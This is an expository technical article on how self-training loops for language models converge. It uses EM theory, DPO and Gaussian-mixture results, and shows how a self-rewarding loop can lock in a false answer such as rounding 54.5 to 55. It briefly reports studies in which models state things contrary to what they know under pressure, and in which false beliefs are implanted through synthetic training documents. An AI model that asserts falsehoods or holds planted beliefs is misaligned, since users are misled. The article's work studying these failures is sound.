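# Fixed points and local optima in the iterative self-improvement of language model honesty

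## Self-training loops, honesty and fixed points

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and answers questions by sampling from those probabilities. After first training the model on a large body of text, developers usually refine it using good answers written by people or people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In self-training, the material comes from the model itself. The model answers a set of questions, some procedure selects the better answers, the developer trains the model on them, and the updated model starts the next round. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes this loop as simple but fragile in practice, because how long the improvement lasts depends on which answers the developer keeps.

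In a self-preference loop, the model generates several answers to each question and ranks them itself, and training then favours the ones it ranked higher. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* because human comparisons are limited in number and quality, while a judge that learns along with the model might not be. But a model that is wrong about some fact may apply the same error both when answering and when ranking the answers, so the loop might settle on answers that are confident, mutually consistent and false.

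### One round on a single question

In Python, `round(54.5)` returns 54, because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number. The rule most people learn at school gives 55. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, a hundred questions on which the two rules disagree. The model gave the school rule's answer in 61% of samples, and it rounds 54.5 to 55.

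In one round of the recipe that Yuan and colleagues used on Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, the model samples four answers. It then marks each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the average is the answer's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal, in which case the pair is dropped. If three of the answers are 55 and one is 54, and the model marks the 55s higher, the pair has 55 as the winner and 54 as the loser. A model that answers 55 61% of the time will give 55 in all four samples about one time in seven. Any pair can then differ only in wording, so the round doesn't directly train the model on the number.

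The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave its loss, which in a shortened notation is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_w)-d_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad d_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

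Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Training penalises the model for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty (Yuan and colleagues used 0.1). The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $d_\theta(y)$ is therefore how much training has changed the logarithm of an answer's probability from its value under the reference. At the start of a round the model and the reference are the same, so $d_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making 55 more likely relative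 to 54 than it was under the reference, and the formula does not include the correct answer.

DPO is a shortcut to the solution of an older problem, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

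The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and it is zero only when they coincide. The optimum has a closed form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,/\,Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the new policy is the old one, reweighted by the exponential of the score. Rafailov and colleagues connect the two formulas through the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$. Only the difference in scores matters, and $Z(x)$ cancels.

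The reweighting can be strong even when the judge's preference is slight. Suppose 54 and 55 are the only answers, and the judge prefers 55 in 52.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, one round multiplies the odds on 55 by $e$, about 2.72, and raises its probability from 0.61 to 0.81. If the developer then makes the new model the reference after each round and the judge's preference stays the same, two further rounds raise the probability to 0.92 and then 0.97. If the developer keeps the original reference, the optimum stays at 0.81 however many rounds follow. If the judge always prefers 55, the loss has no finite minimum, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how much a round raises the probability of 55.

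### Where the score comes from

The formulas hold for any reward, so whether a loop favors true answers depends on where the reward comes from. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model scores its own answers. The scoring prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but has no separate item for factual accuracy. An answer of 55 with a clear explanation of the school rule could score well.

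A developer can also use the model's probabilities as the reward instead of its verdict. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the answer, and the current model is also the reference. If the model gives the answer 55 a probability of 0.61 and the other answer 0.39, the reward for 55 is higher by about 0.45. The share of samples that give an answer estimates its probability, so agreement among samples is a rougher version of the same score. Both the verdict and the probability are self-rewards because a developer can compute them from the model alone.

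A separate reward model adds new information from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a developer trains a second network to predict their choices, and that network usually stays fixed while the language model learns from it. But the two models are often not fully separate. As Rafailov and colleagues note, developers often initialise the reward model from the language model they are about to train, with one extra layer on top. Human labels correct the reward model on the cases they cover, but elsewhere it may well carry over the original model's handling of rounding.

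Known answers are the remaining source of external signal, meaning feedback whose errors do not all come from the model in training. For example, anyone can run round(54.5), get 54, and score the model's answer against it. But Chauhan and colleagues point out that in some loops the model itself writes the program that supplies the answer key, so any error in how it interpreted the problem passes into the key.

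### Honesty and truthfulness

It is hard to call a model a liar when it gives a wrong answer that everything inside it supports. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish three properties in *Truthful AI*. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. Honesty ensures truthfulness only in a system that is also undeluded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction between dishonesty, which is asserting something contrary to the system's internal beliefs, and incompetence, which is failing to form accurate beliefs.

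Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give exact definitions of truthfulness and honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable in question, and honest if no other value is more probable under the agent's own model of the world. An agent can always be honest by reporting its best guess, but it may lack the information to be truthful. They also prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent in a position to guess correctly, so honesty and truthfulness differ when the best guess is wrong.

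Reporting a best guess is a weak standard on its own, because a model that gives 55 a probability of 0.61 can meet it while presenting 55 as certain. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues) therefore requires an honest model to admit what it does not know, and *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires both self-knowledge and faithful expression. Honesty here includes that admission. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

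Measurements confirm that honesty and accuracy can diverge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models for a fact neutrally and then again under pressure to misstate it. Across 27 models from that period and earlier, training compute correlated positively with accurate beliefs (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). When these models were dishonest, they knew the fact and said something else. A self-preference loop could produce the opposite failure, in which a model's statements match its beliefs because both have drifted from the truth.

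### What counts as a belief

All of this requires a definition of "belief" that an experimenter can check. Operationally, a belief is an answer that persists across repeated samples, different wordings and the model's judgments of its own answer. Chauhan and colleagues test persistence across samples by drawing eight answers to each test question and recording what share give the truth, the false belief's answer or something else. Ren and colleagues test it across wordings by asking each question three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect yes-or-no questions, and recording "no belief" if the replies are inconsistent. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, test whether a model that accepts that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also accepts that blackbirds have wings. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency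 of Language Models* (2023) tests persistence across judgments by having the model produce an answer and then asking it whether that answer is correct.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats persistence as a matter of degree and scores how well a belief holds up across a model's other beliefs. For the 12 models tested, the median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for what medicines treat. Ward and colleagues concede that question-answering gives a limited view and that consistency there may not carry over to other settings. A self-training loop that rewards agreement among a model's answers produces the persistence that these tests measure, so it can make a loose guess look like a belief.

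A model might answer 54 with probability 0.60 but prefer 55 in 52.5% of comparisons, perhaps because the explanation with the school rule is more familiar. Its samples and its verdicts conflict, so it has no settled belief. If the verdict stays fixed, $\beta=0.1$ as before and the reference is replaced each round, the probability of 54 falls from 0.60 to 0.36, then to 0.17 and 0.07. After the first round, 55 is already the more probable answer. If the model's answer probabilities represent its credences, then by Friedl and colleagues' definition the honest reply has switched from 54 to 55. That reply is wrong, because Python's rounding has not changed.

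Evans and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy a rule that demands honesty by coming to believe the falsehoods it states, and that training can unintentionally cause this if it rewards both honesty and false statements.

The example is arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether real training would change what the model believes or only what it says. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that training can change beliefs, in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents written around a false claim, for instance that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then set tasks that involved the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Implanted claims mostly carried over into these tasks, survived four turns of argument with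 a second model, and had internal representations similar to those of genuine knowledge. Claims that contradict basic science held up less well. A model with an implanted inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training documents came from outside rather than from the model's own rankings, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can change a belief, but not how often a self-preference loop does.

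Training sometimes changes what a model says without changing what it believes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared assistants' explicit claims with beliefs estimated from their answer probabilities, and reported that training on human feedback can make assistants more likely to make claims without regard for truth. To distinguish this from a change in belief, an experimenter has to measure beliefs and statements separately, before and after training.

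### Where a loop can stop

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the true answer, 54, and let $f(p)$ be that probability after one more round. Running the loop means applying $f$ again and again. For a simple case, suppose each round draws three samples, takes the majority answer as the label, and trains the model until it gives 54 exactly as often as the majority did. With only two possible answers this gives

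$$f(p)=p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

Toth and Galam (2021) study this map in *Deviations from the Majority* as a model of how opinions spread through small discussion groups, and the same arithmetic applies here. The table shows how the probability of the true answer changes from four starting values.

| Round | Start at 0.39 | Start at 0.48 | Start at 0.50 | Start at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
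| 1 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A fixed point is a state that a further round leaves unchanged, so that $f(p)=p$. This map has three, at 0, ½ and 1. A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance, which it does when the slope of $f$ there lies between −1 and 1. The slope is $6p(1-p)$. At ½ it is 1.5, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.015 in one round and keeps growing. At 0 and 1 it is zero, and a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0003. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states that lead to it. Every state below ½ is in the basin of 0, where the model always answers 55, and every state above ½ is in the basin of 1. A model that gives 55 in 61% of its samples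 starts at 0.39, so the loop takes it to 0.

Random label errors don't favor the true answer, because they weaken the true stable point exactly as much as the false one. Toth and Galam add people who go against the majority with probability $a$. At $a=0.1$ the stable points move inward to about 0.15 and 0.85, and from $a=1/6$ up to ½ the only stable point is ½, a coin toss.

Whether a fixed point is good depends on the objective. Suppose the objective is the chance that two samples agree, $p^2+(1-p)^2$. It equals 1 at both ends and ½ in the middle, so the fixed point at ½ is the worst state, and the false end ($p=0$) is as good as the true one ($p=1$). If we add a small external reward for the truth, $0.2p$, the true end scores 1.2 and the false end still scores 1, but a small step away from the false end lowers the score, to 0.84 at $p=0.1$. The false end is now a local optimum, a state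 that no small change improves although a distant state scores higher. A procedure that accepts only small improvements will end there from any start below 0.45. The result of expectation-maximization, a classical method of statistical estimation, depends on the starting point in the same way.

The majority map does not refer to Python, so exchanging the labels 54 and 55 would leave every number in the table unchanged. A real loop has thousands of interrelated questions and a judge that changes along with the answers. It may have many more than three stopping points, and the question is whether the answers at the ones it reaches are true.

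## What the theory of expectation-maximization guarantees

Statisticians have long used loops of this kind to fit models to incomplete data. Expectation-maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977, fills in the missing data with the current model's estimates, refits the model to the completed data, and repeats. A self-training loop has the same structure if we treat the good answers as the missing data. The proof that no round of EM makes the fit worse assumes that the objective stays the same from round to round. Self-training with a fixed reward meets this assumption, but a self-preference loop does not.

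### How EM works

Suppose a researcher has the heights of a thousand adults but no record of their sex, and wants the average height of each sex. Knowing either the groups or the averages would let her estimate the other, so EM starts from a guess at the averages and alternates between estimating who is in each group and recalculating the averages. With guesses of 165 and 178 cm, a standard deviation of 7 cm within each group, and groups of equal size, a person of 175 cm belongs to the taller group with probability 0.72. The researcher then gives that person's height a weight of 0.72 in the taller group's new average and 0.28 in the shorter group's.

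In general, let $v$ be the visible data, $h$ the hidden data and $\theta$ the parameters. The aim is to maximise the log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)=\log\sum_h p_\theta(v,h)$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the researcher saw. The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to do directly. But for any distribution $q$ over the hidden data,

$$\ell(\theta)=\log\sum_h q(h)\,\frac{p_\theta(v,h)}{q(h)}\;\ge\;\sum_h q(h)\log\frac{p_\theta(v,h)}{q(h)}=:F(q,\theta)$$

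because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The gap between the two sides is $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[q(h)\,\|\,p_\theta(h\mid v)]$, which is zero when $q$ is the model's own estimate of the hidden data given the visible data.

The expectation step (E-step) closes the gap by setting $q_t(h)=p_{\theta_t}(h\mid v)$. The maximisation step (M-step) then holds $q_t$ fixed and chooses the $\theta_{t+1}$ that maximises $F(q_t,\theta)$. Together they give

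$$\ell(\theta_{t+1})\;\ge\;F(q_t,\theta_{t+1})\;\ge\;F(q_t,\theta_t)\;=\;\ell(\theta_t)$$

The first inequality holds because $F$ is a lower bound, the second because $\theta_{t+1}$ maximises $F$, and the equality because the E-step made the bound tight at $\theta_t$, so the likelihood never decreases from one iteration to the next.

Noll's *Convergence of the EM Algorithm via Proximal Techniques* rewrites the M-step as maximising $\ell(\theta)$ minus the divergence between the old and new estimates of the hidden data. This resembles DPO when the developer replaces the reference policy each round. The divergence penalty is zero, with zero slope, at the current parameters, so it shortens the steps without adding stopping points.

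### What Wu proved

EM never lowers the likelihood, but this alone does not determine where the likelihood levels off. Wu (1983), in *On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm*, asked whether EM finds a local maximum or only a stationary point, where the slope is zero, and whether the parameter estimates themselves converge. Vaida (2005), in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms*, restates the main theorem. If the parameter values with at least the starting likelihood form a closed and bounded set, and the function maximised in the M-step varies continuously, then the likelihood rises to a limit, and any point that the estimates approach again and again is a stationary point with that likelihood. If the likelihood also has only one peak and a differentiability condition holds, EM converges to the maximum.

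Without that single peak, Wu's theorem doesn't guarantee a global maximum or even a local one, since a stationary point may be a saddle. Vaida cites a published example in which EM converges to a local minimum. Wu's theorem also doesn't show that the parameters converge. Vaida proves that they do if the stationary points are isolated and the M-step has a unique maximizer at each of them, which is nearly always true in practice.

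Vaida's own example estimates the correlation from twelve pairs of numbers, eight of which are missing the second number. The likelihood has two equally high peaks, at correlations of about −0.58 and +0.58, and a saddle at 0. EM converges to the negative peak from any negative start, to the positive peak from any positive start, and to the saddle from exactly 0. The majority map behaved the same way. In a second version of EM on the same data, the M-step has two equally good answers. If EM always chooses the one with the opposite sign to the current estimate, the estimate alternates between the peaks forever while the likelihood converges.

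All of this assumes that each M-step finds the maximum. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps per round, so it is a form of generalised EM, in which the M-step only has to improve the bound. Nomakuchi's *Does GEM Converge to MLE Under Wu's Conditions?* (2005) gives a counterexample to the version of Wu's theorem that covers this case. The best parameter value is 0, the estimate starts at 1, and a cap limits successive moves to ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Every move raises the likelihood, but the moves add up to at most ½, so the estimate never gets below ½. A self-training run whose learning rate shrinks too quickly could stall in the same way, even though its score rises each round.

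### The record on Gaussian mixtures

How often EM reaches a poor solution depends on the problem. Researchers have studied this most closely for Gaussian mixtures, in which the data come from several groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and the task is to find the groups' centres. The heights are a mixture of two such groups.

With two groups of equal size and known spread, EM almost always succeeds. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2016), in *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, put the true centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and assume unlimited data. In one dimension, a round of EM then takes the estimate $\lambda$ to

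$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)}\big[\,x\,\tanh(\lambda x/\sigma^2)\,\big]$$

The fixed points are $\mu$, $-\mu$ and 0. The first two describe the same mixture with the group names exchanged. Zero is unstable, and EM ends there only if it starts there. When $\mu=\sigma$, ten rounds starting from a guess infinitely far from $\mu$ bring the error below 1%. Like the majority map, this map has two stable points with an unstable one between them, but here both stable points are correct because $\mu$ enters the formula through the data.

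Even with two groups, a small change in the set-up can create a wrong fixed point. *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018) studies EM on groups of unequal size when the true sizes are given. If the starting guess has the centres the wrong way round, EM assigns the larger size to the wrong group and may never reach the true centres. With true centres at 1 and −1, wrong fixed points appear when the larger group's share drops below about 0.77. They disappear if EM also estimates the sizes, because it can then correct the mismatch by changing the sizes instead of moving the centres.

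With three or more groups, the guarantee fails even in favourable conditions. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro had conjectured that, with unlimited data and groups of equal size, every local maximum is also a global one. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) disproved this with two true centres fairly close together and a third far away. The likelihood has a local maximum near the arrangement with one estimated centre between the close pair and the other two at the distant centre. Reaching the best solution from there would require moving one of those two across the empty gap, which small improvements never do. Spreading the true centres further apart can make this local maximum worse than the global one by any margin.

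They also construct mixtures of $M$ groups for which EM almost always ends in such a trap when $M$ is large. Started from randomly drawn data points, it reaches a bad stationary point with probability at least $1-e^{-cM}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. The construction nests clusters within clusters, and a start can succeed only if it puts a suitable number of centres in each cluster at every level. If every starting centre falls near some true centre, the recursion in the proof gives a suitable start a chance of at most 63% with four groups, 20% with eight, 2% with sixteen and 0.02% with 32. These mixtures are worst cases, so the figures don't show how often EM fails on ordinary data. But the mixtures rule out a general theorem that EM from a random start finds the best solution.

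One of the two remaining kinds of positive result requires a good starting point. *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2018) shows that, for well-separated groups, EM at least halves the largest error each round if every estimated centre starts within a certain distance of its true centre. That distance is a little less than half the smallest distance between true centres, which gives an explicit size for the basin of attraction of the correct answer.

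The other approach uses more components than there are groups. Gradient EM replaces the maximisation over the centres with a gradient step. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* that it recovers $m$ well-separated groups from random starts with high probability if the model has on the order of $m\log m$ components. With the extra components, every group is likely to have one nearby from the start. However, *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) points out that the extra components also make standard gradient methods slow down in the final phase.

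In Zhou and colleagues' setting, the data come from the true mixture and the likelihood is highest at the truth, so spare parameters that help EM reach the maximum also help it find the truth. Language models have a great many parameters too, and this spare capacity can help a self-training loop reach the maximum of its objective. It is useful for truthfulness only if the true answers are at that maximum.

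### Self-training with a fixed reward

Several methods for training models to reason fit the EM scheme closely. In STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that reached the right answer. ReST-EM (Google DeepMind, 2023) samples many solutions per question, keeps those that pass an automatic check and retrains the base model on them. EM Policy Gradient (2025) alternates between sampling reasoning and training on it in proportion to its reward.

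The visible data are the question $x$ and the fact that the answer passed the check. The hidden data are the text $y$ that the model wrote, including its reasoning. Let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The probability of passing is then the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

and it plays the part of the likelihood. The E-step asks how the texts are distributed given that they passed, which is $q_t(x,y)=\mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)/J(\theta_t)$. A developer can sample from this distribution by letting the model answer and discarding the failures. The M-step maximises the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the texts that remain, which is ordinary supervised training. Jensen's inequality gives

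$$\log\frac{J(\theta_{t+1})}{J(\theta_t)}=\log\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right]\ge 0$$

The last step holds because leaving the model unchanged would make the right-hand average zero, and the M-step does at least as well as that. So the expected reward never falls, and the same argument works for any fixed, nonnegative reward. At the current parameters, the M-step's objective has the same gradient as $\log J$, so a small reward-weighted gradient step, as in policy-gradient methods, is a step of gradient EM.

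In practice the steps are not exact. When STaR's model fails a question, the developer shows it the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, which may differ from what the model would have written unaided. Sampling also introduces error. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, four samples will all be wrong 96% of the time, and the question then contributes nothing to that round. If the correct answer has probability zero, it never appears in the samples, so that state is a fixed point regardless of how answers are checked.

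For the rounding question, a check that runs `round(54.5)` accepts only 54. With a sufficiently flexible model, one exact training round raises the probability of 54 from 0.39 to 1. If the answer key instead contains 55, the same round lowers that probability to 0. The theorem applies equally to both cases because it concerns the reward.

A wrong judge that gives partial credit has the same effect more slowly. Suppose it always gives four marks to the answer 55 and three to 54. Each exact round multiplies each answer's probability by its mark and then rescales, so the probability of 54 falls from 0.39 to 0.32 and then to 0.26. The expected mark rises from 3.61 to 3.68 and then to 3.74, as the theorem requires.

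### When the model supplies the reward

In a self-preference loop, the judge changes along with the answers. Let $J(\theta;\phi)$ be the expected score that a model with parameters $\phi$ gives to answers from a model with parameters $\theta$. An exact round with the current judge gives $J(\theta_{t+1};\theta_t)\ge J(\theta_t;\theta_t)$. In the next round, the new model marks its own answers, so the starting score is $J(\theta_{t+1};\theta_{t+1})$. EM provides no inequality between this score and $J(\theta_{t+1};\theta_t)$, so its argument that the likelihood never falls does not carry over to the loop's score.

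| | Heights | STaR and ReST-EM | Self-preference loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible data | Heights | Question, and that the answer passed | Question |
| Hidden data | Sex | Reasoning and answer | Which answer is better |
| E-step | Estimate each person's group | Keep the answers that pass | Rank answers by the model's own judgment |
| M-step | Recalculate the averages | Train on the kept answers | Train on the ranked pairs |
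| Objective | Likelihood of the heights | Probability of passing | Changes with the judge |

An artificial judge shows how badly this can go. Let $p$ be the probability of 54, and suppose the judge marks down whatever the model says often, giving 54 a mark of $(1-p)^2$ and 55 a mark of $p^2$. An exact round then turns $p$ into

$$\frac{p(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2}=1-p$$

so the model goes from 0.39 to 0.61, back to 0.39, and so on forever. In every round the expected mark rises from 0.238 to 0.286 by that round's marks. When the new model marks the answers again, it is back at 0.238. A log of within-round gains would look like steady progress.

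A real judge would probably not behave like this, and many self-scored loops do converge, but their convergence needs its own proof. The table also shows that the heights and the passed checks are facts from outside the model, which limit what it can infer about the hidden data. In a self-preference loop without external labels, by contrast, only the model's own judgments determine which answer counts as better.

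### A convergence theorem for self-rewarding

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, offer a proof for a loop of this kind. They describe it as similar to EM, and their Theorem 3.1 states that it converges. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{x;\;y,y'\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;y,y',x,z)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary training on example answers and is optional in this framework. The second is the DPO loss, with $\beta=1$, on pairs of answers that the current model writes. The label $z$ records the winner of each pair. In the labelling step, the developer holds the model fixed and chooses the labels that minimize the loss, so the winner is the answer whose probability has risen more relative to the reference policy. In the learning step, the developer holds the labels fixed and chooses the parameters that minimize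 the loss.

The proof takes a few lines. The labelling step can't raise the loss, because it could always have kept the old labels. The learning step can't raise it either, because it could always have kept the old parameters. Linking these steps across rounds gives a sequence that never rises, and a sequence that never rises and has a lower bound must converge. (The proof calls the loss "upper bounded by 0" where it needs a lower bound, but neither term can be negative, so this is easy to repair.)

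At most, this shows that the values of the loss converge. The parameters and labels might not, and Noll lists several ways in which EM's values can converge while its parameters cycle or diverge to infinity. Divergence is a real possibility here. The theorem assumes that the learning step has a minimum, but the labels follow the model's own ordering of the answers, so a sufficiently flexible model can push the DPO loss towards zero by making its existing preferences ever stronger. Without the term for example answers, the loss then has no minimum.

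The larger problem is that the sampling distribution changes. The pairs come from $\pi_{\theta_t}$, so each round has its own loss function, but the proof treats the loss function as the same in every round. Suppose the reference policy gives the answers 54 and 55 equal probability and the current model gives 55 a probability of 0.61. The model then ranks 55 higher. Two samples differ 48% of the time, and a pair of identical answers contributes $\log 2$ whatever the parameters. The loss starts at 0.60. If training raises the probability of 55 to 0.97, the loss on the same pairs falls to 0.38. The next round draws new pairs, of which only 6% differ, and the loss rises to 0.65. Training on the new pairs cannot bring it below that, so the loss is higher at the end of the second round than at the end of the first.

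In this example the loop still converges. The loss approaches $\log 2$ as the model approaches always answering 55, and it would approach the same value if the model approached always answering 54. As with the majority map, neither convergence nor the limiting value depends on which answer is right.

Wang and colleagues' proof would hold if a developer sampled the answers once and reused the same pairs every round, because the loss would then be a single function. But a model flexible enough to fit all its labels would reproduce its first ranking in the second round, and the loop would preserve the initial model's preferences from then on.

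Wang and colleagues say that a self-rewarding loop doesn't guarantee accurate rankings, and their method gives less weight to rankings on which successive versions of the model disagree.

### A guarantee that needs an extra penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, treat the changing sampling distribution more carefully. They study SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), which also trains on pairs of answers from the current model, with labels from preference annotations. Its objective averages over answers from $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained, so there is only one function to analyse, and it includes the shift in sampling. Wu and colleagues point out that the performance difference lemma, a standard tool for proving global guarantees in reinforcement learning, no longer applies once the reward depends on the policy.

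Training with unmodified SAIL provably reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, but that point may not be a global optimum. Wu proved a similar result for EM in 1983. The objective is guaranteed to have a single peak only within a distance $B$ of the starting parameters $\theta_0$, where $\beta B$ is less than about 0.174. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this region contains only models whose implied preference between any two answers is weaker than about 59 to 41, so training that produces stronger preferences leaves the region.

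Their remedy is to subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$ from the objective. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalised objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on the whole allowed range of parameters:

$$\|\nabla J_\gamma(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;2\mu\,\big(J_\gamma(\theta^*)-J_\gamma(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best point in that range and $\mu$ is a positive constant. The slope can then be zero only where the objective is already at its maximum, so training can't get stuck at a worse point. The proof covers log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a network, within a bounded distance of the start. What training reaches is the maximum of the penalised objective, and the annotations and the reference policy determine where that is. If the annotators prefer 55, so will the model.

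The theorem doesn't cover a model that labels its own answers, but a small calculation suggests what such a penalty would do there. The objective is again the chance that two samples agree, $p^2+(1-p)^2$, but now minus the penalty, with $\gamma=2$ and the original model, at $p=0.39$, as the reference. This objective has one peak instead of two, at $p\approx0.31$, and the loop ends there from any start. The penalty keeps the model from becoming certain, but it puts the peak near the original model's value, on the wrong side of ½.

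Wu and colleagues mention that a developer could use the previous round's model as the reference, although their analysis assumes a fixed one. If the developer does that here and trains to the peak each round, the probability of the true answer falls from 0.39 to 0.31, then 0.21, then 0.13, and continues towards zero.

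## What a loop converges to when the model scores its own answers

EM's guarantee fails when the judge changes along with the answers, but for the simplest self-rewards we can still calculate where the loop stops. If the score is the model's own probability for an answer, or agreement among its samples, exact training ends at the answer the model favoured at the start. That can be a large improvement when the model's errors are scattered over many answers. But if the model favours one wrong answer, as it does for `round(54.5)`, training makes the error permanent.

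### Sharpening and hidden knowledge

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a model can't learn new facts about the world by processing its own output. Yet models trained on their own output often score better on tests. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute the gain to "hidden knowledge", meaning good answers that the model can recognise but has difficulty producing. Training reduces the computation needed to produce those answers.

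A model can quickly compute the probability of any finished text, but finding its most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly). Suppose a model starts its answer with "Rounding" 60% of the time and with "Python" 40% of the time. After "Rounding" it has ten equally likely continuations, so each of those texts has probability 0.06. After "Python" one continuation has a 90% chance, so that text has probability 0.36. A decoder that always picks the likeliest next word starts with "Rounding" and never finds the likeliest text. Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of decoder finds the likeliest text once that text's probability exceeds ½, so training only has to raise the probability above ½.

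They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward, and their theorems use the self-reward $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before self-training. They analyse two training methods. One samples $N$ answers to each question and trains the model on the most probable of them. The other maximises the self-reward minus the usual divergence penalty, and its exact optimum is

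$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}\,/\,Z(x)$$

Sampling can only sharpen a model towards an answer that turns up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

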